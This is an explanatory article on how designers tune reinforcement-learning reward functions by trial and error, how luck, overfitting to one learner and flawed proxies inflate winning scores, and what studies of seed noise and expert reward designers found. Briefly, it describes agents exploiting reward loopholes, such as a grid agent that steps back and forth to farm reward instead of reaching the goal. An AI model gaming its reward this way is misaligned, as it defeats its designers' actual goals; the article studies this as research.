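# When Designers Optimise the Score Instead of the Goal: Trial-and-Error Design and Goodhart's Law

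## How a reward function is designed by trial and error

In trial-and-error design, designers change part of a learning system, run it, check its score and keep the version that scored best. That version is not always the one that best meets their goal. This problem is especially awkward in reinforcement learning, where designers often adjust the reward function, the rule that defines success for the learner.

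### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting in an environment such as a board game, a simulated robot or a road. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. In most tasks, the steps are grouped into episodes, such as one game, one drive or one attempt to lift a cube. The total reward over an episode is the episode return. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which a learning algorithm adjusts over thousands or millions of steps so that the return tends to rise.

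Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give two simple examples. In the first, an agent on a grid of squares gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal square. Its return is minus the number of steps, so the agent with the highest return takes the shortest route. In the second, a reward of 1 for winning a board game and 0 for everything else makes the average return equal to the probability of winning. A person wrote the rule in both examples, and Mathewson (2024) observes in *The Reward Problem* that people write most reward signals.

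Many algorithms give less weight to later rewards than to earlier ones. They maximise a discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. With γ = 0.5, a reward only ten steps away counts for about a tenth of 1%. The discount factor is one of several settings, or hyperparameters, that the designer picks along with the algorithm. Another is the learning rate, which governs how far each new experience shifts what the agent has learned. The algorithm, its settings and the environment together make up the learning context in which a designer tries out a reward function.

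A design's score also depends partly on chance. Training usually begins from random initial values, the agent takes some random actions to explore, and an episode may begin from a random position. A number called the seed fixes these random choices for a training run, so changing only the seed can give the same design a different score.

### Why designers replace a faithful reward

Textbooks usually advise designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve and to leave the method to the agent. For many tasks such a reward is easy to write, with 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note that practitioners rarely use these sparse rewards because agents can struggle to learn from them.

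For example, a robot arm might be rewarded only for picking up a cube and holding it at a target height for two seconds. An algorithm improves a policy by finding which behaviour brings more return, but an arm that moves at random will almost never succeed. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the other 9,999 all return 0 and provide no basis for preferring one behaviour to another. The one success is also hard to learn from, because it contains hundreds of movements and the single reward at the end does not show which of them mattered. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe the same problem in driving, where much of the value of a trip lasting minutes or hours depends on how it ends.

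So designers write a denser reward. For the cube, they might give some reward for moving the gripper closer, more for lifting the cube and still more for holding it in place. Adding rewards as hints is called reward shaping. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policies unchanged, but designers do not seem to use them much. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 clearly contained shaping. They studied eight in detail, and none separated the hints from the true reward or offered any guarantee that the hints were harmless.

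Careless hints can change the task. On the grid of squares, suppose the designer replaces the −1 rule with a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every other step. The agent can now keep collecting rewards by stepping away from the goal and back again, while reaching the goal would end the rewards. Without discounting, the policy with the highest return never reaches the goal.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for automating reward design, describes choosing a reward function as a trade-off between one that is easy to learn from but poorly matches the designer's intent and one that matches the intent but is too sparse to be useful. It is hard to tell from reading a reward function how easy it will be to learn from or how well it matches the intent, so designers train an agent with it to find out.

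### The design loop

In each trial, the designer proposes a reward function, often a weighted sum of several terms, trains an agent with it and scores the result. The score may be a curve, a success rate or an impression from watching the agent move. If the result disappoints, the designer changes a weight or adds a term and trains again, stopping when the behaviour is good enough or time runs out. Researchers jokingly call this procedure "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. The agent's search for actions that earn more reward takes place inside the designer's search for rewards that produce a better agent.

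The choice of reward function can greatly affect how well an agent performs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports one round in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. Each was used to train a separate agent for a million steps. The best agent succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. The procedure then kept the best agent's reward function for revision.

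Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the designer's search a formal statement. They separated the reward, which the agent learns to accumulate, from the fitness, by which the designer judges the outcome. In the form that later work mostly uses, the reward design problem is to find

R* = arg max E[F(A(R))], over all R in the set of candidate reward functions.

Here A(R) is the policy that a learner A produces when it trains on the reward function R, F is the fitness of that policy, and E is the average over everything random in the process. In the 2009 version, the fitness function scored the agent's whole history of learning, averaged over a range of environments, so a reward function that taught the agent quickly also got credit for the early steps. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system in which a language model writes the reward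 functions, applies F to the policy and adds the realistic restriction that the designer can learn a policy's fitness only by testing it. The design process has to be a loop because nobody can compute F(A(R)) from R without training a policy and testing it.

Singh and colleagues showed that the obvious reward function, one equal to the agent's fitness, can be a poor choice. They put an agent in a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry, and it could not eat while thirsty. Drinking did not itself increase fitness. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a value to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and let the agents learn for 75,000 steps.

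Many of these reward functions produced more fitness than any that depended on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The difference of 0.04 is a small penalty for thirst, which is not part of the fitness function. Only penalties in a narrow range around 0.04 produced more fitness than the rewards without a thirst penalty. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but produced little fitness.

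The result gives designers a good reason to use trial and error, because a reward that differs from the goal can serve the goal better, and the right difference may be too subtle to guess. But the formula includes the learner, A, as well as the reward, R, and the best reward for one learner in one set of environments may not be the best for another learner or in other environments.

### Three numbers a designer may watch

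In the formula, the designer compares designs by their fitness. In practice, a designer may look at any of three numbers, which are easy to confuse because two of them are returns.

One measure is the return under the reward function just written. Training software can plot it without extra work, and it is useful within a single design because a flat curve is a sign that learning has stalled. However, it can't be used to compare one design with another. Suppose an agent in the cube task averages a return of 40 per episode, and the designer then doubles every reward and changes nothing else. The same behaviour now averages 80, but the arm lifts the cube exactly as often as before. Knox states that rescaling a reward function by a positive factor doesn't change the set of optimal policies. Adding a constant doesn't change it either when all episodes have the same length, because an extra 1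 per step adds 200 to the return of every 200-step episode, good or bad. A real learner may train somewhat better or worse on larger numbers, depending on its learning rate, but the height of the curve doesn't show which.

A fixed reference reward solves this part of the problem. Each agent trains on its own candidate reward, and the designer then scores all the agents with the reference reward. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, separate the designer's fixed objective reward from the agent's reward, which has adjustable parameters. The designer looks for the parameters that lead the agent to earn the highest average objective reward. Public test environments often come with a hand-written reward function that can serve as the fixed reward. However, someone designed that function too, and it may contain hints of its own.

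The third number is a task metric, a measure of success defined separately from the reward function used in training. For the cube, it could be the share of attempts that end in a two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. Knox and colleagues point out that trial-and-error design typically needs such a measure, whether explicit or in the designer's judgement, because the reward function keeps changing. A task metric doesn't show why an agent did badly. For example, an agent may crash often because it learned poorly or because the reward function made crashing worthwhile, and distinguishing the two also requires the return. Only three of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail reported the return.

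### From the winning score to the goal

Even a sensible score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

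Goodhart's law does not specify how a measure stops being a good measure. When a designer keeps the top-scoring trial, the difference between its score and how well it meets the goal has three parts.

- **Luck.** The designer wants the average fitness of a design but sees the score from one seed or a few. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be one that chance pushed upwards.
- **Fit to the conditions of the trial.** A design may really be good, on average, with the algorithm, settings, environment and length of training that the designer used, and worse with others. Knox and colleagues suspect, for instance, that designers typically train for longer once they have settled on a reward function than they did while choosing it.
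- **A measure that misses the goal.** The score may leave out something that the designer cares about, in which case a design can score well everywhere and still disappoint.

Some invented figures show how the parts add up. Suppose the winning design for the cube task scored 0.90 in the trial but averages 0.80 over 20 new seeds, so luck accounts for 0.10. With the algorithm and room that will be used in practice, the average falls to 0.65, so another 0.15 came from fitting the design to the trial's conditions. The designer then watches the recordings and finds that in some of the successful holds the arm jerks too violently for anyone to stand near it. Only 0.50 of all attempts are acceptable, so the last 0.15 comes from the measure. Running more seeds would have revealed only the first loss. Some of the parts can be negative, since a design can do better in use than in the trial, but selecting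 for a high score pushes at least the luck part upward.

### How common the practice is

In one of two small surveys of how designers work, Knox and colleagues corresponded with researchers who had published on reinforcement learning for driving. Researchers from eight publications explained how they had designed their reward functions, and all had used some version of the same method. They wrote a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. Researchers seldom mention this method in their published papers.

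Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners from two large companies' AI research divisions and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function within the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had used trial and error for their most recent one. If the 24 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 73% to 99%. They were volunteers, so that range understates the uncertainty, but the two results agree and no other survey contradicts them.

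The same practitioners could name more than one way of judging a reward function. Eighteen watched the agent after training, and 15 plotted some performance metric. Six plotted the return from the reward function they were still changing, although a designer can double that return without improving the agent's behaviour.

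## The first view: the winning trial was lucky

Suppose a designer's score leaves out no part of the goal and would average exactly the right number over many repeats of a design. On the first view of trial-and-error design, picking the highest score still misleads the designer, through luck alone.

### The best of several noisy scores

Write the score of design i as

xᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ

where qᵢ is the design's true quality, meaning its average score over endless repeats, and eᵢ is noise from the seed and the test. The noise averages zero. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how far a score typically strays from the truth. Such a score is unbiased: if the designer picks a design by tossing a coin and then reads its score, the score is right on average. If the designer reads the scores first and then picks the highest, it is too high on average.

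The case of two equally good designs shows why. The higher of their two scores equals the average of the scores plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, but the gap is never negative, so the higher score is on average too high by half the average gap. If the noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so half the gap averages about 0.56σ.

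With more designs of equal quality, the average overstatement rises to 1.16σ for the best of five, 1.54σ for the best of ten and 2.51σ for the best of 100. The growth is slow, so an AI agent that runs 100 trials overnight overstates its winner by less than one σ more than a person who runs ten. Short searches aren't safe either, because the best of five already has nearly half the overstatement of the best of 100. If every design averages 100 and σ is 20, the best of ten scores about 131 on average in the search, but averages 100 when the designer runs it again.

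Real noise need not follow a bell curve. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, warn against judging an algorithm by a single run, since "Perhaps we just got lucky?" In a draft of the same work, they plot many runs of one algorithm on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill. The average run needed about 425 steps, but few runs were near that average; most needed about 500 steps and some only 250. A designer who saw a 250-step run would have seen a real but uncommon result, and a repeat would probably take twice as long.

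### When the designs really differ

Designs usually do differ in quality, so a high score is partly luck and partly evidence of a good design. Suppose the designs that a designer thinks up have an average quality of m, and their qualities have a standard deviation of τ around it. Quality and noise are independent, so the scores have variance τ² + σ². The best straight-line prediction of quality from score has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the score. The noise is unrelated to quality, so the covariance is just τ². This gives

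E[q | x] = m + B(x − m), with B = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the formula gives exactly the average quality of all designs that score x. It pulls every score towards the average m, so statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage. If quality varies as much as the noise does, B is one half, and half of any lead over the average is luck. If the designs are all equally good, B is zero.

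For example, suppose m is 100, σ is 20 and τ is 10, so B is 0.2. A design that scores 140 then has an expected quality of 108. The top scorer of ten designs will, on average, score about 134 and have a true quality of about 107.

The formula doesn't include the number of trials, so a score of 140 gives an estimated quality of 108 whether it was the only score or the highest of 100. Longer searches tend to produce higher winning scores, which shrinkage reduces by more. But the designer has to know m, σ and τ to use the formula. Running one design several times gives an estimate of σ, and the spread of scores across different designs then gives an estimate of τ. A designer who runs every design only once can't separate the two.

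*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options, such as investments, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which analysts start from a prior belief about how good the options are and adjust each estimate towards it, as the shrinkage formula does.

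They illustrated the curse with three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The original paper contained a simulation error that made the curse look too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction, and these are some of the corrected figures, in units of the noise's standard deviation:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
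|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of one. The overstatement shrinks as the real differences between options grow. But a designer whose options differ by about as much as the noise will still see a badly inflated score, even though they choose the right option nearly three times in four.

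In some reward design problems, the real differences between versions are very large. The success rates for the button-pressing robot arm ran from 0% to 89%, and noise of a few percentage points could hardly have produced that spread. If the scores had a standard deviation of 30 points and the noise had one of 5, B would be 0.97. Luck matters more late in a search, when the designer is choosing between versions that are all fairly good.

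### Stopping at the first good score

Many designers stop when a score is good enough, rather than running a fixed number of trials and taking the best. This also inflates the score, but in a different way.

Suppose again that every design averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and that the designer stops at the first score above 130. Each trial has a 6.7% chance of scoring that high, because 130 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The chance of stopping within ten trials is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The winning score averages about 139, but repeat trials of the same design average 100.

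The length of the search does not affect the size of this error. The stopping score averages 139 whether the designer stops on the first trial or the fortieth. A designer who passes the mark on the first trial can truthfully report trying one design once, but the score will be as inflated as if 39 failures had come before it.

In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) names this form of the problem after satisficing, the economists' word for settling for a good enough option. The overvaluation arises whenever someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a threshold, even if they don't compare it with other options.

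A similar problem in statistics is optional stopping, in which a researcher looks at the data before deciding whether to collect more. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured its effect by simulating experiments with no real effect to find. A single planned test at the usual significance level gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the researcher tests after 20 observations per group, then adds ten more per group and tests again if the first result is not significant, the rate rises to 7.7%. If the researcher starts with ten per group and tests again after each additional observation per group, up to 50, the rate is 22.1%.

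"False-Positive Psychology" examined optional stopping and three other freedoms: choosing between two outcome measures, deciding whether to adjust for gender, and dropping one of three experimental conditions. A researcher who used all four would find a false effect 60.7% of the time. The paper also reports an experiment with 20 students in which using such freedoms produced a significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger.

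The designer of a learning system can likewise choose which number to read, which seeds to average, which environments to show and when to stop training. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of agents that play Atari video games, warns that researchers who select which seeds to report can run into this multiple-comparisons problem without knowing it. Fresh trials can also raise the false-positive rate faster than the psychologists' repeated looks did. The simulation that reached 22.1% ran up to 41 tests, but each test reused all the earlier observations, so the results tended to agree. Trials with new seeds are much closer to independent, and 41 fully independent tests would have an 88% chance of producing at least one false positive.

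None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding when to stop collecting data, and report that many of their own colleagues thought the practice nearly harmless.

### How much difference a seed makes

How much this matters depends on σ, which can be large in reinforcement learning because an agent produces its own training data. An agent that reaches the goal early by chance collects more useful experience, while an unlucky one may keep collecting useless experience for a long time.

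*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm, TRPO, and the same settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed significantly on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), even though both came from the same algorithm and settings. If the curves had been labelled as two different algorithms, a reader would have concluded that one was clearly better.

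One such split shows that this can happen but not how often, since there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. But the same paper has other signs of large noise. On HalfCheetah, an algorithm called DDPG had an average return of 5,037 (95% confidence interval 3,664 to 6,574) and one called ACKTR had 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131). The two intervals overlap widely.

Researchers at the time often did little to guard against this noise, and some exploited it. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Henderson and colleagues complained of papers that reported only the top few of several runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several known codebases included routines to search for the best seed.

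Agarwal and colleagues followed in 2021 with a study of Atari 100k, a benchmark in which agents learn video games from only 100,000 steps of play. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that several widely cited improvements vanished or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for statistical uncertainty. They recommended the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs, so one very lucky run has little effect on the result.

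### Seeds in reinforcement learning for language models

Much reinforcement learning is now used to train language models. Typically the model writes answers to questions, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how their rewards compare. The score is usually the percentage of test questions the trained model gets right.

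Some of the noise comes from the test alone. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate answers, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds more than three points.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of many training runs, describes the result of choosing by such a test. A saved version of a search agent scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions each. With 500 questions from each source, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. At 36 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the small test could not distinguish versions that differed by less than that.

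Training also adds noise. Verma puts the standard deviation between seeds at about five points. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust an image fed to a small model. In its worst case, a task called ToolMind, three runs that differed only in the order of the questions and the random sampling of answers ended at 69.8%, 87.0% and 78.6%. On four other tasks, the standard deviation was between 1.7 and 3.1 points.

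*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes a search that was misled by random variation. The researchers were training models to reason in Greek, and accuracy would not improve. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the random seed. Three seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or method they had been interpreting. Those runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so the problem isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

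A paper's headline result can also come from a favourable seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a modified GRPO with the ordinary version on AIME problems. When the model had one attempt at each problem, the modified version scored 1.0 point higher with the main experiment's seed, but 0.1 and 0.5 points lower with two other seeds. When the model had 256 attempts, the modified version scored higher with all three seeds, by 4.4 points with the main seed and by 3.4 and 2.3 with the others. The main seed gave the modified version its best result on both measures, which would happen fairly often by chance. Repeating the experiment with other seeds showed that only the gain at 256 attempts was consistent.

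Other recent experiments found much less noise:

- In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), three seeds gave standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points, averaged over six mathematics tests with 32 answers to each problem. The new method beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points with every seed.
- In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation on programming problems was 0.2 to 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion. The designs ranked in the same order with every seed.
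- In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), five seeds of GRPO gave standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.3 points on models of four sizes, against gains of 5.6 to 9.6 points from the proposed method.
- In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs had averages within about half a point of their mean over six tests, but on AIME 2024 alone they ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%.

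These results conflict less than they seem to. The small figures mostly come from larger models, or from scores that average many answers over several tests. The large figures come from small models, single tasks or runs that occasionally go wrong. Researchers may also be more willing to publish repeats that agree.

Reinforcement learning may add some noise beyond that of supervised training. *SD-Search* (2026) reports standard deviations across five training seeds of 0.8 points for two reinforcement learning methods and 0.7 for a supervised one, which is hardly a difference. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) offers a possible reason for any gap. In GRPO, the model samples its own answers during training, which adds to the randomness from shuffling the data and setting the initial values.

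The best of ten equally good designs would beat its own true average by about 0.8 points if the standard deviation were 0.5 points, and by nearly 8 if it were 5. Many published improvements are smaller than 8 points, so a designer who doesn't know the standard deviation can't tell a real improvement from a lucky seed.

### Is the highest score still the best choice?

Keeping the design with the highest score is often the best choice, even if the score is flawed. If the designer has no other reason to prefer one design and all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage moves every score towards the same average by the same proportion. The order does not change, so the design with the highest score also has the highest expected quality. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, distinguishes the curse, which is an over-optimistic estimate of value, from a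 bad decision.

Choosing by score can still improve true quality. In the example with m = 100, σ = 20 and τ = 10, the highest-scoring of ten designs has an average true quality of about 107, compared with 100 for a design picked at random. If τ were 20, the winner's true quality would average about 122. Both gains are real, but smaller than the winning scores of about 134 and 144 suggest.

But besides ranking trials, designers use the number to decide whether to stop, whether to put the system into use and whether it beats somebody else's. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) objects to comparing a new method's score on the seeds used for tuning with a rival's score on fresh seeds. In that comparison, only the new method's score includes the luck of selection.

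Lucky scores do the most harm when the designer is deciding whether to stop. Suppose that the designer needs a quality of 130, and that m, σ and τ are 100, 20 and 10 as before. About 9% of trials will score above 130, so a designer who stops at the first such score will probably do so within about ten trials. The designs chosen this way have an average quality of about 108, and fewer than one in 100 of them has a quality of 130 or more. A single score would have to be 250 before the expected quality reached 130. A designer who understood this would keep searching or repeat the promising trial instead of declaring success.

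When some scores are noisier than others, the design with the highest score can be the wrong choice, as well as having an inflated score. Noise is unequal whenever a new design with one run competes with an established design that has many. Suppose the established design has averaged 112 over 25 runs and a new one scores 125 on its first. Averaging 25 runs cuts the noise from 20 to 4, so B for the established design is 100/(100 + 16), or 0.86, and its expected quality is about 110. For the new design, B is still 0.2 and the expected quality is 105. The established design has about a 71% chance of being better, even though its score is 13 points lower.

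Some designs also have noisier scores than others. Verma found that training with numbers stored in 4 bits had about a third of the standard deviation across random seeds that training with 16 bits had. Picking the top score favours noisier designs. For example, a designer might have five steady designs that average 105 with a standard deviation of 5, and five erratic ones that average 100 with a standard deviation of 30. If the designer runs each once, the highest score will come from an erratic design about nine times in ten, although every steady design is better on average.

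Whether that is a mistake depends on what the designer keeps. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, for example, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an unfinished version of the language model OLMo-2 on arithmetic and rewarded its answers at random, regardless of whether they were correct. Before this training, the model got 13.5% of test problems right. Of 16 runs on the same stored answers, the best reached 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 percentage points.

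Reusing the winning reward function with a new seed would give about 18% on average, though someone who ran only the winning trial might conclude that the function was excellent. The jump from 13.5% to 80% is still far too big to be luck in the test, so the model from that trial could do the arithmetic. A designer who keeps the trained agent keeps the benefit of lucky training and loses only the benefit of lucky testing, while one who uses the reward function to train again, on a new robot or for longer, loses both.

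## The second view: designers fit the reward to one learner and misstate the task

On the second view of trial-and-error design, two faults are common even among designers who track the right task metric. The reward function may work only with the algorithm and settings used in the trial, or its best policy may not be the behaviour the designer wanted. Repeating a winning trial with fresh seeds shows whether its score was lucky, but does not reveal either fault.

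The main evidence comes from Booth and colleagues, who trained agents with thousands of reward functions for one small task and then watched 30 experts design rewards for it. In *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, Booth (2024) reports that experts write rewards to suit a particular algorithm and often fail to express what they want, even in a trivial setting.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues adapted the task, Hungry Thirsty, from one by Singh and colleagues. The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves between squares. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, which returns with a probability of 10% on each later step.

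The task metric is Singh and colleagues' fitness measure, the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

A reward function again consists of four numbers, which are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither, in that order. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduces the task metric exactly. Booth and colleagues say that a reward function encodes the task if its best policy matches the one for [0, 0, 1, 1] for every placement of the food and water.

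### What counts as an overfit reward

In supervised learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. Booth and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards, with the reward function in place of the model and learning contexts in place of the examples. Write M(r, D) for the average task metric of agents that train with reward r in the learning contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a few contexts D₁, drawn from a wider range D, if there is another reward r₂ for which

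M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D).

For example, with the designer's own algorithm, an agent might stay fed for 50 steps under r₁ and 45 under r₂, while the averages over four algorithms are 20 steps under r₁ and 40 under r₂. Both comparisons use averages over many runs, so a lucky seed does not make a reward count as overfit.

Whether overfitting matters depends on D. A designer who will only use one algorithm with one group of settings loses nothing by choosing r₁, but someone who reuses that reward to compare algorithms may be badly misled. Booth and colleagues give the example of an ablation study, in which researchers remove part of an algorithm to see whether that part helps. If they tuned the reward with the part in place, performance may fall without it only because the reward no longer suits the learner.

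Designers often adjust the reward to help a struggling learner. Of the 24 practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed, 13 had changed their reward function because the agent's progress had levelled off. Only seven had changed it to close a loophole the agent was using.

### The same rewards under different settings

To test how much a reward's success depends on the learner, Booth and colleagues built 5,196 reward functions. They gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped rewards that plainly favoured staying at the water. They trained ten agents with each reward using Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state. The score was the total number of fed steps over 2,000 training episodes, so it reflected how quickly agents learned as well as how good their final policies were. They then changed the discount factor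 (0.99, 0.8 or 0.5) or the learning rate (0.05 or 0.25) and ranked the rewards again.

The rankings barely agreed. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement, is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12 for the three pairs of discount factors and 0.11 for the two learning rates. Ties aside, a tau of 0.12 means that two rewards picked at random are in the same order in both rankings 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

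Some rewards failed in one context and succeeded in another. One of them, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], penalises the agent on every step unless it is neither hungry nor thirsty. Over 1,000 new runs, agents trained with it were fed for about 6 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 with 0.8. A penalty of 1 on every step adds up to a discounted total of about −100 with a factor of 0.99, but only −5 with 0.8. Agents with the higher factor probably did worse because the learner has to move its estimates much further before the benefit of eating stands out.

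Some of the disagreement, however, was due to chance in choosing the winners. Booth and colleagues found a different best reward for each discount factor, then ran the leading rewards 1,000 more times each. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the best reward for one discount factor still beat a top-three reward from another. Both exceptions involved [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at 0.99. At 0.8 it averaged about 107,000 fed steps over training, compared with about 88,000 for the original winner. At 0.5 it did at least as well as the original winner.

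Among the re-run rewards, one had the highest average at all three discount factors. The original search missed this because it picked the best of 5,196 rewards based on ten runs each. That reward was still sensitive to the learning rate. At a rate of 0.25, it averaged about 54,000, while the best reward at that rate averaged 77,000.

Noise also pulls rank correlations towards zero, since two noisy rankings disagree even if the true orders are the same. Ranking the rewards twice in the same context would show how much of the disagreement came from noise, but Booth and colleagues do not report doing this. Many of the 5,196 rewards are also ones no designer would write.

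### Rewards written by experts under four algorithms

To compare algorithms, Booth and colleagues used 107 more realistic rewards, which the experts in their study had written by hand. All 107 rewards led to the right policy when the food and water were close together. The researchers trained agents with each reward under Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks: DDQN, which estimates the value of actions much as Q-learning does, and PPO and A2C, which adjust the policy directly.

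Tau was 0.25 between PPO and A2C and 0.13 between PPO and Q-learning. For the other four pairs, it was between −0.08 and −0.01. With only 107 rewards, chance can move tau by about 0.13 either way, so some of these pairs may agree weakly. PPO and A2C had the same best reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], which is the task metric.

With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents scored a total of 232,055 over 5,000 training episodes, and A2C agents scored 107. That is about 46 fed steps per episode with DDQN and one every 47 episodes with A2C. This gap was among the largest in the experiment, so luck probably widened it. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank by nearly half, but DDQN agents still scored about nine times as high.

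### Thirty experts at work

The computer experiments show that a reward can suit one learner and not another. To test whether designers choose such rewards, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities: 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. The definition of an expert was fairly generous, since participants qualified by having done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth.

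Each participant had an hour, was paid $40 and could win another $10 if their agent was among the ten best. They chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, then trained an agent. The screen showed the task metric, the return under the participant's own reward and a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants had to train at least three agents, and after 55 minutes they submitted one of the configurations they had tried.

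The designers tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two used a single reward throughout. Half of the designers pointed out a specific error at least once before changing a reward. Others guessed, including one who said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." All but one (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the reward [0, 0, 1, 1].

The researchers then retrained agents with each participant's rewards, using DDQN, PPO and A2C at fixed settings. They called a participant's final reward overfit if, with at least one of the three algorithms, a reward the participant had tried and rejected led to over 20,000 more fed steps, or four more per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in an easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfit by this test.

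Participant 20, for instance, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The second reward is close to the first multiplied by 100. The larger numbers probably disrupted learning because the learner's other settings suited smaller ones. The submitted reward also produced one of the largest gaps in score between PPO and A2C.

The 68% figure probably overstates how common overfitting was. Each final reward was compared with about three rejected rewards under three algorithms, and it counted as overfit if it lost any one of these roughly nine comparisons by enough. If noise alone had a 10% chance of causing such a loss in each comparison, independently, 61% of final rewards would count as overfit even if none were. In an appendix, Booth and colleagues use a stricter measure that averages each reward's score over the three algorithms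 before comparing. By that measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit.

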